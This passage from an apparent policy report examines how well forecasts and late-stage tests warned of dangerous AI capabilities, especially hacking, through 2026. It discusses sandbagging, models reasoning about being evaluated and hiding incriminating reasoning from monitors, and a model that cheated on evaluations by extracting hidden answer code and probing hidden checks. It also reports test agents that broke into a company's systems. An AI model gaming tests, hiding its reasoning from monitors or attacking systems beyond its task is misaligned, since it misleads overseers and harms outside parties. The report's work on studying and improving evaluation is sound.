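At all three doubling times, the horizon would grow from one hour to 160 hours within five years, since even the slowest takes 51 months. Only the 89-day doubling time would get it there within two years. Similarly, at 65% of the pace *AI 2027* predicted, something expected in two years takes about three. A reader who took from the story only that AI would do a large share of programming within a few years would have been much better served than one who relied on its exact months.

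This success is partly due to selection. Researchers build tests for abilities that companies are already working on, and people chart the abilities that are improving. Nobody has listed the skills that forecasters expected but that did not appear, so the rate of false alarms is unknown. This is a serious gap for governments, because the early signal in the worked example lost its value once false alarms became common enough.

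The record is also of little help in forecasting general AI. There is no agreed way to measure it, so forecasters have no trend to extrapolate. Experts disagree about whether it will arrive within ten years almost as much as they disagree about the date.

### From general AI to one dangerous capability

Even an accurate forecast of when general AI will arrive would be weak evidence about when a particular dangerous ability will. A machine that outperforms people at every task could by definition plan a network attack or help someone poison people, so the date for general AI is roughly the latest date for those abilities. A government can learn almost nothing from it about how much sooner they might arrive. For example, the o3 model succeeded at virology troubleshooting more than 20 years before the survey's median date for machines that outperform people at every task.

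Different abilities also improve at different times. Second Thoughts gives the example of someone in 2013 who might have used a chart of speech recognition scores to make a decent guess at the 2015 scores, but could not have known that reading comprehension would improve rapidly after 2016. Similarly, a forecast based on programming may transfer fairly well to finding flaws in software, where a computer can check whether an attack worked, though forecasts of cyber capability still need checking against their own history. It transfers much less well to helping a novice grow a virus, where success depends on laboratory skill and may take weeks to confirm.

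## Are late estimates of dangerous capabilities precise?

A government that distrusts early forecasts can wait until a developer has built a model and then have someone test it. The worked example treated this late test as perfect to keep the comparison simple. Real tests are far from perfect, and the best-known one lost much of its precision in 2026 as models became more capable.

Dangerous-capability tests, in which a model attempts tasks that resemble parts of an attack, are slow to run. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the work involved in a similar test of software skills. The testers first connect the model to a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools and carries out its commands. They adjust the scaffold on a few practice tasks and then run the model six times on each task in a larger set, about 1,000 runs in all. Several people review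 any run that looks like cheating. The process takes at least a week or two, and METR lacks the capacity to test every model. In mid-2026 it had no time horizon, and so no late estimate of this kind, for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7.

### What a failed test leaves open

A test result is only a lower bound on a model's ability, because a model that fails might succeed with better tools, different instructions or more attempts. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example. In one test, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of buffer overflows, a common type of software flaw. When another team gave the same model a better scaffold, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when it could try several times.

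In September 2026, a much newer model's score also depended on how it was tested. ARC-AGI-3 is a test in which a model has to work out the rules of an unfamiliar game. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that Astra scored 62.7% when the testers wiped its reasoning after every move and 99.9% when they let it keep its reasoning. A regulator with a limit of 80% would have passed the model in the first set-up and stopped it in the second.

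Some researchers quoted in Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* complained that Astra's best scores relied on heavy prompt optimisation. That is a reasonable concern for a fair comparison of companies, but it matters much less in a safety test, because an attacker would use whatever set-up worked best.

According to Barnett and Thiergart, testers worried about misuse need to get more out of a model than any attacker could, but they don't need to find its true limit. They have some advantages, since a developer can give them a version without safety training or let them train the model further on the dangerous task. They lose these advantages if someone publishes or steals the weights. They can probably still outdo amateurs, but may not match a state with its own specialists, whose skills are secret. So the same test can give good evidence about what a lone criminal could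 do with a model but poor evidence about what an intelligence agency could do.

### Models that recognise a test

A model might also do badly on a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. For example, a model that recognised a test of hacking skill could deliberately fail it, and its developer might then give it too few safeguards.

METR (2026) reported in June on its pre-release evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The testers observed "substantial situational awareness and reasoning about the evaluation environment" and reported that Sol cheated to get higher scores, but they did not report that it had underperformed on purpose, which is known as sandbagging. The evidence so far shows that a model can reason about being tested, which is a precondition for sandbagging, but it does not show that sandbagging has spoiled METR's results.

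Testers can look for sandbagging by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes using an AI system to review GPT-5's reasoning. The review helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was probably not strategically underperforming, and it also found many cases of cheating. This check works only while the model writes its reasoning honestly. METR therefore approved of OpenAI's decision not to train its models against their written reasoning, because such training might teach a model to leave out incriminating thoughts.

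That makes good behaviour hard to interpret. METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol's misconduct was so easy to see, since it suggested that OpenAI would notice something worse. If a future model misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, because the model could have learnt to avoid detection. METR thinks nobody could find out whether it had with an ordinary test before release, because such a test would not give outsiders enough access to the developer's internal systems.

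Testers could also train the model to do its best on the dangerous task. Barnett and Thiergart accept that this might work when people already know what a good answer looks like, as with known software flaws. But if the model could find a type of flaw that no human has discovered, testers would have no examples to train it on.

### How much do testers miss?

*Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, by Bova, Di Stefano and Han, uses a mathematical model to show how lower bounds can mislead. The model places all tests on a single scale of severity. A system has a true level of danger, y, which nobody can observe, and it fails every test above that level. Below it, the tests detect the danger at a rate r, which the authors call test sensitivity and which can vary along the scale. The testers' estimate is the highest level of danger they detect.

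Suppose a government has set a threshold at y* and a system has passed it. Only tests between y* and y can show this, because easier tests say nothing about the threshold and the system fails harder ones. To find the chance of detection, divide the stretch between y* and y into thin slices. The chance that the tests in one slice catch the system is r times the width of the slice. Multiplying together the chances that every slice misses gives the chance that the testers miss the crossing altogether, so

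chance of detection = 1 − e^(−∫ from y* to y of r(u) du)

If r is 2 throughout, the testers miss a system half a unit past the threshold 37% of the time and a system a full unit past it 14% of the time. If r is only 0.5, they miss the same two systems 78% and 61% of the time. Once a system is well up the scale, its true level exceeds the testers' estimate by an average of 1/r, which is half a unit when r is 2 and two units when r is 0.5.

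These figures determine how much a clean result should reassure officials. Suppose they think there is a 30% chance that a new system is half a unit past the threshold and a 70% chance that it is below the threshold. If tests with r at 2 find nothing, the 30% falls to about 14%. With r at 0.5 it falls only to 25%, so officials who waited for the test have learnt very little.

The paper describes two ways testing fails. In one, testers increasingly underestimate the danger as systems improve. In one of the paper's examples, r is 2 up to level 6, where the testers' resources run out, and 0.1 from there to level 10. By the formula, a system at level 6 would seem about half a unit less dangerous than it is, but one at level 10 would on average seem 3.6 units less dangerous. The earlier years of accurate estimates make this worse, because they give people a reason to trust the tests.

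The other failure is late detection, which happens when testers concentrate on dangers below the threshold and neglect those just above it. Suppose the threshold is at 5 and r is 0.5 up to level 6 and 0.1 after that. The testers then have a 41% chance of missing the crossing, even if the system reaches level 10. Moving the threshold to a part of the scale with few tests raised that chance above 80%.

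Bova and colleagues advise splitting a limited budget between tests just beyond what current systems can do and tests of more severe dangers. Testers who work only near the frontier use past estimates to aim their next tests, and because those estimates are already too low, the errors accumulate. If testers build only the tests for a distant threshold, they see no trend towards it, and a government might cut their budget because nothing seems to be happening.

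They also warn that the longer testers delay building a good set of tests, the more they will have to spend in a shorter time for even a moderate chance of detection. Testers who delay will know less about how fast the danger is growing, and so about where to aim their tests. Because tests take time to build, a government that plans to rely on one in 2029 may have to commission it in 2027, based on a coarse forecast of which capability will matter.

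The model is unsuitable for calculating real detection rates. The paper says r is hard to infer from real tests, and it assumes there are no false positives. I would add that the formula treats misses at different levels as unrelated, which may be its most optimistic assumption.

If the testers have chosen a poor scaffold, or the model is sandbagging, every test may fail at once. If the chance of this is one in ten and r is 2, the testers would miss a system two units past the threshold 12% of the time instead of 2%. Adding more tests of the same kind would hardly help.

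### Precursors as earlier warnings

Testers can get earlier warning by looking for simpler skills that a dangerous ability depends on. Pistillo and Stix (2024), in *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, call these precursory capabilities and define them as "but for" skills, without which the dangerous act is impossible. They compare an AI system to a thief who wants to empty a vault and must pick the lock, which takes skill with tools, which takes hand-eye coordination.

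One proposal for AI is based on nuclear safety, where engineers map the chain of events that could lead to an accident. It would arrange the precursors of each dangerous ability in zones that lead up to a red line, a level of risk that is unacceptable without adequate safeguards. One example is scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. A system has to understand that people can affect it before it can reason about undermining their oversight. In the last zone, it can game tests without anyone noticing, so testers would need to raise the alarm while it is still in an earlier zone.

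A precursor helps a government only if someone reports it. Pistillo and Stix found in 2024 that developers mostly shared test results at release or later. OpenAI released GPT-4o that May and published its account of the model's risks 12 weeks later. Pistillo and Stix recommend that developers tell a government AI safety institute about a precursor as soon as their own tests detect it, and that the institutes share the information with one another securely.

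Testers can measure whether a model has a precursor to a dangerous ability, but they still have to forecast when the ability itself will follow. Barnett and Thiergart describe two ways that forecast can go wrong. The first is that the gap between the precursor and the dangerous ability is shorter than testers expected. If the gap is nine months and testers check every six months, they will have between three and nine months' warning. If progress doubles in speed, the gap shrinks to four and a half months, and about a quarter of the time the dangerous ability will arrive before testers have found the precursor.

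In the second case, there is no gap between the two abilities because something else produces both at once. The scaffold that raised GPT-4 Turbo's score from 5% to 71% could have done this for any two skills that depended on it. An AI system might also gain the dangerous ability by an unexpected route that doesn't require the skill being tested. A "but for" skill is by definition one that the dangerous ability requires, but testers can only guess which skills meet that definition.

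Precursors are still worth testing for, since an unreliable warning is better than none, but their absence doesn't prove that a developer can safely continue. Barnett and Thiergart think that AI systems that might act against their developers' wishes could already be dangerous during training and internal use, so even testing them promptly after training may be too late.

### Where METR's scale runs out

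METR finds a model's time horizon by plotting its success rate on tasks against the time people take to do them, then fitting a curve. This works well if the model completes the short tasks and fails the long ones. Lee found that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, which made it difficult to estimate an upper limit on its ability.

METR had tried to prevent this in January 2026 by more than doubling the number of tasks that take people eight hours or longer, from 14 to 31 out of 228. But METR (2026) noted in March that none of the tasks was longer than 30 hours, and by May it was warning that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, adds in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the human completion times for long tasks are more often guesses.

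The choice of curve also affects the estimate. METR's curve is very sensitive to how well a model does on very easy tasks. For recent models, METR found that reasonable alternatives could lower the 50% horizon by up to 35% and double the 80% horizon. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI systems than tasks that take two minutes. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

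METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon also depends on how it treats cheating. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In one task Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer, and in others it used intermediate submissions to discover the hidden checks. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gives Sol a horizon of 11.3 hours. Counting it as success gives over 270 hours. Discarding those runs leaves no data for several of the most informative long tasks and gives an estimate of 71 hours, with a range up to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

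The table converts each range into months of AI progress, assuming that horizons double every four months. METR published the first range in its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

| Model and treatment of cheating | Estimate | Range | Width of range in months of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 2 hours 42 minutes | 75 to 350 minutes | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | 15 |
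| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counts as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 12 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating runs discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 39 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counts as success | Over 270 hours | Outside the reliable part of the scale | Unknown |

METR's uncertainty about what Claude Opus 4.6 could already do equalled more than a year of progress. With the cheating runs discarded, the range for Sol is wider than the 30 months that separated the fastest and slowest forecasts of when AI could do a month-long task. METR can compare models with one another somewhat more precisely, because many errors affect all of them in the same way, but this doesn't help it judge whether a model has crossed a threshold fixed in hours.

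METR did not consider any of its figures for Sol robust. It still concluded, from other test scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, that Sol could not fully automate AI research and was not far ahead of other models. That was probably the right judgement, but it means that a late estimate depended partly on extending a trend, the method governments would hope to improve on by waiting.

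In November, Kinniment and colleagues published METR's next update and said in its title that the relevant capabilities were "getting harder to measure". Newsroom America reports that they added tasks estimated to take people far longer than the original ones. The new tasks should extend the scale, but the accuracy of its upper part will depend on those estimates. When ErnestScribbler took account of people's failed attempts at the existing tasks, models' horizons rose by 28 to 47%. Replacing the estimates with measurements would be expensive, since timing three specialists on each of 40 40-hour tasks would take 4,800 hours of skilled work. The new tasks also may not stay hard for models for long if horizons keep doubling every few months.

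### When waiting helps

A late test is much more precise than an early forecast if a computer can check the answers, the tasks extend well beyond the level of ability that matters, and the model passes. If a model repeatedly breaks into realistic practice networks, officials no longer need to debate whether models will be able to do so within five years. A failure is also informative if skilled testers have tried many set-ups and the model has come nowhere near succeeding.

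Officials cannot infer from even a clear pass how useful the ability is outside the test. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that in October 2026 AI agents completed 46% of its staff's research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. In a breakdown by type of work, the agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that serve models to users. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two that lead its general index of capabilities. A test can therefore understate what a model could do with better tools and overstate what it achieves in messier conditions, and testers cannot tell from the score alone which error is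 larger.

More access to a company's internal evidence does not always remove doubt. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of the evidence that Anthropic showed METR and later redacted had several plausible interpretations, and researchers from both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Infobae reported that progress on Anthropic's own index of test results had become 1.9 times as fast, with a range from 1.5 to 2.8. Employees estimated that the latest model made them up to 12 times as fast, but METR treated these estimates as very weak evidence.

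Waiting is least likely to make an estimate more precise when the ability takes weeks to check, lies beyond the hardest available task, or is one that a model has a reason to hide. For example, it takes weeks to check whether a model can help a novice grow a virus, and some developers could not rule this out in 2025 even though their models were finished. A government that waits for this kind of test loses lead time and may get an answer about as uncertain as the earlier forecast.

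## How much warning was there before AI could attack computer networks?

An AI's hacking skill is easier to test than its ability to help someone grow a virus, and it is the only dangerous capability whose arrival outsiders can follow in public documents. Officials and developers published forecasts, test results and warnings about it from January 2024 to December 2026, so anyone can measure the time between a warning and the event it concerned.

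### Forecasts that were too slow

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre forecast in January 2024 that AI would make cyberattacks more frequent and more damaging over the next two years, but that more advanced uses were unlikely before 2025. The forecast has held up well. An intrusion in which AI did 80 to 90% of the work became public in November 2025, 22 months after the forecast.

The centre's next forecast, from May 2025, looks weaker. NCSC thought it unlikely that anyone would develop fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks "to 2027". On 1 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the government, announced that two OpenAI models had taken over a hardened network without human help. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the network was a simulation, so the forecast was wrong only if a simulated attack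 counts. But a company that relied on the forecast to put off strengthening its defences until 2027 would still have been waiting when AI models were close to carrying out such attacks.

AISI estimates time horizons for hacking tasks much as METR does for software tasks, but at an 80% success rate. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had shortened its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May. A tenfold increase would take 27 months at the first rate and 16 at the second. If a government had begun work in November on a law that took 22 months, as New York's did, it would have expected to finish five months before the tenfold increase. On the February estimate, it would finish about six months after the increase.

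Two new models then beat both trends. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 followed. In May AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend. It had checked its February estimate by leaving out one model at a time, and the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. That check tested how well the existing data agreed with one another, not whether the rate would change, so a minister who took the range as the full uncertainty would have been badly misled.

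Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cyber tests into one index and found Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. Someone extending that trend would have expected a model this good in about November 2026. The jump was clearest in turning known flaws into working attacks. Epoch was much less sure that Mythos Preview was a big advance in finding flaws, which earlier models already did well.

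AISI also misjudged how hard its own test would be for AI models. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, the simulated network that the OpenAI models took over, and that a model solved it the first time AISI used it. The institute had expected the test to stay difficult for some time, according to RFJ's *OpenAI pulvérise un test de cybersécurité ultra difficile* (2026) ("OpenAI smashes an ultra-difficult cybersecurity test").

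The rough forecasts correctly predicted the direction of change but misjudged its speed, and since 2025 they have mostly erred in the same way. Adjusting forecasts of other capabilities by the same seven months would be rash, especially where a computer can't grade the answers.

### OpenAI's ratings

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a policy dating from December 2023, ties safeguards to levels of capability, and the two levels that matter for hacking are "High" and "Critical". On 19 November 2025, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max System Card* (2025) stated that the new model was not High but that the company expected models to reach that level "in the near future". Three weeks later, OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) partly explained this expectation by reporting that scores in capture-the-flag exercises, where a player breaks into practice systems to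 find hidden text, had risen from 27% to 76% between August and November. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported that the company was now planning as if each new model might be High.

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI gave GPT-5.3-Codex that rating, 78 days after the first of these warnings and 57 days after the second. The *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) says the rating was a precaution, because the company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold but could not rule it out. The model may have fallen short, in which case the warnings came more than 78 and 57 days before any model reached the threshold.

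OpenAI gave less notice for the next level, Critical. A model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. On 7 August, after a few days of testing an unreleased model called Astra, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. It confirmed the rating 25 days later, on 1 September.

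Those 25 days separate two judgements about the same model. Astra may already have had the ability on 7 August, in which case the announcement gave no warning before the ability emerged. It did give warning before the model's release, and OpenAI could give people more time to prepare by delaying that release.

OpenAI wrote the definition of Critical, ran most of the tests and made the decision, but its *Path to Astra* (2026) does set out the evidence. Astra scored 100% on a public test of writing attacks. Because the answers might have been in its training data, OpenAI built a second test from 20 recently disclosed flaws, and Astra did far better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also exploited two previously unknown flaws. Three months later, AISI's result provided some outside support, as Astra solved Zero Energy in every completed run, while Sol, which OpenAI had rated High,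 never solved it.

### A breach during a test

In July 2026, before either Astra announcement, OpenAI agents taking a cyber test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Astra was not involved. OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the breach, but those safeguards are of little use if a developer tests models without them.

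Leicht observes that the worst risks so far seem to have come from the most safety-conscious organisations. He thinks this will pass, because it reflects their current access to the most dangerous models. Until then, it complicates the case for waiting for a late estimate of hacking skill, because testers have to switch off a model's safeguards and tell it to attack, and can cause the harm they are trying to measure. A government that relies on such tests needs secure places to run them before the model arrives.

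### The Five Eyes warning

The cyber security agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US (the Five Eyes) issued a joint warning, *The AI shift in cyber risk*, on 22 June 2026. They expected the most advanced models to exceed what industry was prepared for. The warning's most exact prediction was "The timeline is not years, it is months."

Journalists disagreed about what the Five Eyes agencies' statement meant. The Decoder's *Five Eyes intelligence alliance says frontier AI models could reshape offensive cyber*, following the Guardian, took it to mean that models able to bring down governments and businesses were months away. CyberScoop understood the agencies to expect that hacking abilities which developers were restricting would be widely available within the year. These readings imply very different lead times, because the first is about when dangerous abilities will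 first appear and the second is about when existing ones will become widely available.

The Five Eyes agencies were late to warn of the onset of this capability. They were warning about the near future 76 days after Anthropic had announced a model that could already complete a simulated attack on a company network. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* had reported in April that the model was the first to finish "The Last Ones", a 32-step simulated attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It succeeded in three of ten attempts, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16 steps on average. The simulated network had no active defenders.

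The statement worked better as a warning of wider use. According to a later FBI alert, criminals began running largely automated attacks on real organisations in August, six to ten weeks after the statement. The agencies were also right to expect trouble from "malicious actors", but they did not mention that a model might attack a company on its own, as OpenAI's agents did the next month.

### How long until anyone can download it?

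For many defenders, the date that matters is when a hacking capability becomes available in open-weight models. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that the best open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones at hacking, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The 4-month figure comes from short tasks, on which GLM-5.2, released in June, matched closed models from February. The 7-month figure comes from simulated networks, where GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model from the previous November. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has few simulated networks.

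If open models lag by 4 to 7 months, a downloadable equivalent of Mythos Preview, which dates from April, would appear between August and November 2026. AISI warned against assuming that open models would repeat the unusual jump so quickly. Epoch's figures support that caution a little, since Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the newer GLM-5.3 at the upper end of AISI's range. Counting from Astra's Critical rating, the same lag would put a downloadable equivalent of Astra between January and April 2027.

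The lag could shrink further if developers can copy one another. In September the NSA, the FBI and the US cyber security agency CISA warned that companies in China were "distilling" American models (training their own models on the American models' answers) on an industrial scale. The lag also doesn't reflect differences in price. At the developers' advertised prices, tasks that both models solved every time cost $12.50 each with Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro. For the same money, an attacker could make about 45 times as many attempts with the DeepSeek model, and so may not need the best one.

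| Warning | Event | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| NCSC, May 2025: fully automated advanced attacks "unlikely to 2027" | AISI reports models taking over a hardened simulated network, 1 December 2026 | 19 months, but the forecast pointed to a later date |
| OpenAI, 19 November 2025: High expected soon | Precautionary High rating, 5 February 2026 | 78 days |
| OpenAI, 5 February 2026: High rating | Critical rating, 1 September 2026 | 208 days, though OpenAI had forecast no date |
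| Five Eyes cyber security agencies, 22 June 2026: "months" | Announcement of Mythos Preview, 7 April 2026 | 76 days too late |
| The same | Largely automated attacks on real organisations, from August 2026 | 6 to 10 weeks |
| The same | Critical rating, 1 September 2026 | 71 days |
| OpenAI, 7 August 2026: Critical not ruled out | Critical rating, 1 September 2026 | 25 days |

Apart from the NCSC's forecast, every lead time in the table is under seven months. That is long enough to install software fixes and set up access controls, but far too short for any of the laws whose timetables are known.

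### What people did with the time

Anthropic gave companies in Project Glasswing access to Mythos Preview, which was not on general sale, so that they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had a similar model. The programme offered up to $100 million of free use. Epoch counted the serious flaws that 21 notable organisations recorded. The number was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May.

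Epoch doubts that the model alone explains the number of flaws found, because the programme also sharply increased spending on the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws. Results from curl, a heavily checked piece of software for transferring data, support this doubt. Its maintainers had already used several AI scanners, and Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. But for deciding whether early access helps, it hardly matters whether the model or the extra spending was responsible, because the warning prompted the spending. The number of flaws found does not show how many customers installed the fixes.

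OpenAI's High rating led to milder restrictions. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* says the company trained GPT-5.3-Codex to refuse plainly malicious requests and used automated monitors to send suspicious ones to a weaker model. Users who needed the advanced functions could apply for trusted access, Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI at first limited advanced cyber work with Astra to a small group of testers, with other defenders to follow. Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into helping with an attack, compared with 59% for Sol, before counting the separate monitors. This is a real improvement, but it may only slow down someone who can keep trying.

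OpenAI also paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks and held back its large runs for longer, until 28 August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes these delays to the Hugging Face breach and the early evidence about Astra. Because the two came within weeks of each other, it is hard to know whether the test results alone would have led OpenAI to delay.

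Governments mostly acted by controlling who could use the models and by issuing advice. In June the US government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, while its own intelligence agencies had early access. According to Leicht, officials accepted the release of Fable 5 only after Anthropic showed them how its filters would block dangerous requests. A ban by nationality is quick to impose, but it keeps the models from foreign defenders, including those in the allied countries whose agencies joined the Five Eyes statement shortly afterwards.

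Those agencies told companies to disconnect systems that don't need to be online, install fixes faster, deal with unsupported equipment, tighten access and rehearse for a breach. They acknowledged that none of this was new. In December the NCSC repeated much of the advice and asked for flaws to be dealt with "within hours, not days", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. If companies had not done these things after years of being told to, they may have needed something other than a vague date from the Five Eyes.

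### Did it reduce harm?

The best evidence of harm since then is the FBI's alert of 13 November about ARTEX, a free tool that uses AI models to automate most stages of an intrusion. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) dates criminal use of the tool to August or earlier. Attackers took personal information on about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. In another case, attackers compromised a backup service and gained access to more than 2,250 of its customers' systems. In some intrusions, attackers went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours.

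Most of the attackers' systems that investigators examined ran on Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's Flash family, which is cheap and has few guardrails. Restricting Mythos Preview and Astra did not stop these attacks, but it may have prevented worse ones by keeping attackers on weaker models. ARTEX's developer withdrew it on 8 October, but copies and a paid version are still circulating.

Sceptics of the April warnings point out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several tests and that no catastrophe followed its launch. Epoch replies that some of the tests used an early version of Mythos Preview, and that Anthropic gave its partners a much better one. The quiet months after GPT-5.5's launch could mean that the danger was exaggerated, that OpenAI's safeguards worked, that defenders had fixed enough flaws in time, or that criminals are slow to change their methods. Counting attacks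 can't show which of these explanations is right, because nobody observed the same months without the warnings and restrictions.

Comparing Glasswing companies with similar ones outside the programme would help a little, but the results would be hard to interpret. Anthropic was trying to protect the most critical software, whose makers probably attract more attacks and have better security to begin with.

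Attributing an attack to AI is also difficult. The Jakarta Post lists recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British ministry. But in mid-November, just as the FBI published its alert, outages hit Microsoft 365, American air traffic and several banks. On 17 November, Stanton (2026) reported in *What is ARTEX?* that officials had linked none of these outages to ARTEX or to AI. People who had just read the alert could easily have counted all of them as evidence that it was right.

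The danger defenders are preparing for has meanwhile grown. GPT-6.2 Astra's typical successful run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours and cost $168, against 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The simulation was easier than a real target in some ways. No human defenders were watching, AISI had disabled one of the usual Windows protections, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. But the NCSC thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

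Otto (2026) reported on 1 December, in *FBI's Countershift cyber campaign focuses on thwarting attackers' use of AI tools*, that the FBI had begun a 90-day campaign to help organisations defend themselves against ARTEX-style intrusions. The campaign will end around the start of March 2027, within the period when a downloadable equivalent of Astra would appear if the lag holds. A company that needs a year to replace its unsupported systems would finish after that period, even if it had started on the day of the Five Eyes warning.

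## What does acting on a false alarm cost?

Since 2025, most forecasts of AI hacking skill have predicted slower progress than occurred, and anyone who trusted them prepared too late. But acting too readily also does harm. In the worked example, a false alarm only wasted the 10 units that the government spent on preparation. In practice, a false alarm can also delay something useful, leave behind a rule that nobody removes, and make people less willing to act on the next warning. Researchers have measured some of these four harms much better than others.

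### Money and effort: swine flu in 1976

In early 1976, swine flu infected about 230 soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, and killed one. Scientists thought the virus was related to the one that caused the 1918 pandemic. On 24 March, President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate every American, and Congress soon provided $135 million for it.

Vaccination began on 1 October. By mid-December, about 45 million people, roughly a fifth of the population, had received the vaccine, and there was still no epidemic. Doctors were reporting Guillain-Barré syndrome, a paralysis that is usually temporary but can be fatal, in people who had recently received the vaccine. The government suspended the programme on 16 December. Researchers later estimated that the vaccine caused about one extra case for every 100,000 people who received it, or about 450 cases.

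The $135 million came to about 60 cents per American, a low price for protection against a pandemic. The injuries discredited the programme more than the spending did. The federal government also eventually paid tens of millions of dollars in compensation for them, because Congress had made it liable after insurers refused to cover the manufacturers.

*The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg's review of the programme for the US health department, criticised officials for treating two decisions as one. Manufacturers had to start making the vaccine in spring if it was to be ready for winter, but the government could have waited until autumn to decide whether to inject anyone. A stockpile would have used much of the same money without paralysing people. Officials who wanted to vaccinate at once argued that flu can cross a country in weeks. The programme took more than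 ten weeks to reach a fifth of the population, so stockpiled vaccine might have reached most people too late.

The 1976 swine flu warning counts as a false alarm, even though a pandemic of swine-origin flu arrived in 2009, because a warning 33 years early doesn't help anyone plan a vaccination campaign.

### Lost benefits: the delay of GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue a passage of text in fairly convincing English, but withheld the full version. The company feared people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others, and automate abuse, spam and phishing. It published a small version at once, larger ones in May and August, and the full model on 5 November, almost nine months after the announcement.

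In August, before OpenAI released its own version, two recent computer science graduates rebuilt a model of the same size, using about $50,000 worth of cloud computing, and published it. When OpenAI released its version, it reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

Nobody measured what the public lost through the delay, but it was probably little, because GPT-2 had few commercial uses and researchers could study the smaller versions in the meantime. The same nine-month delay would do far more harm with a more useful model, such as one that companies would rely on for programming or medical research. Some of the people harmed may never know it, such as a patient whose treatment arrives a year later than it might have.

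The decision hurt OpenAI's reputation more than it hurt its users. Some researchers accused the company at the time of exaggerating the danger to get publicity, and opponents of AI restrictions have since cited the episode as a case of a developer calling a harmless model "too dangerous to release". That phrase came from headlines. OpenAI had described the decision as an experiment and admitted it was unsure the decision was right, but few people remember that.

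The warning was also less foolish than its critics suggest. Within a few years people were using stronger models for spam, phishing and political propaganda, and OpenAI now publishes reports on the accounts it closes for such misuse. OpenAI had predicted the right kinds of misuse, but the model it warned about was too weak to make much difference, so the warning was premature. Even so, the harm has so far been milder than the worst fears of 2019.

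### Rules that nobody removes

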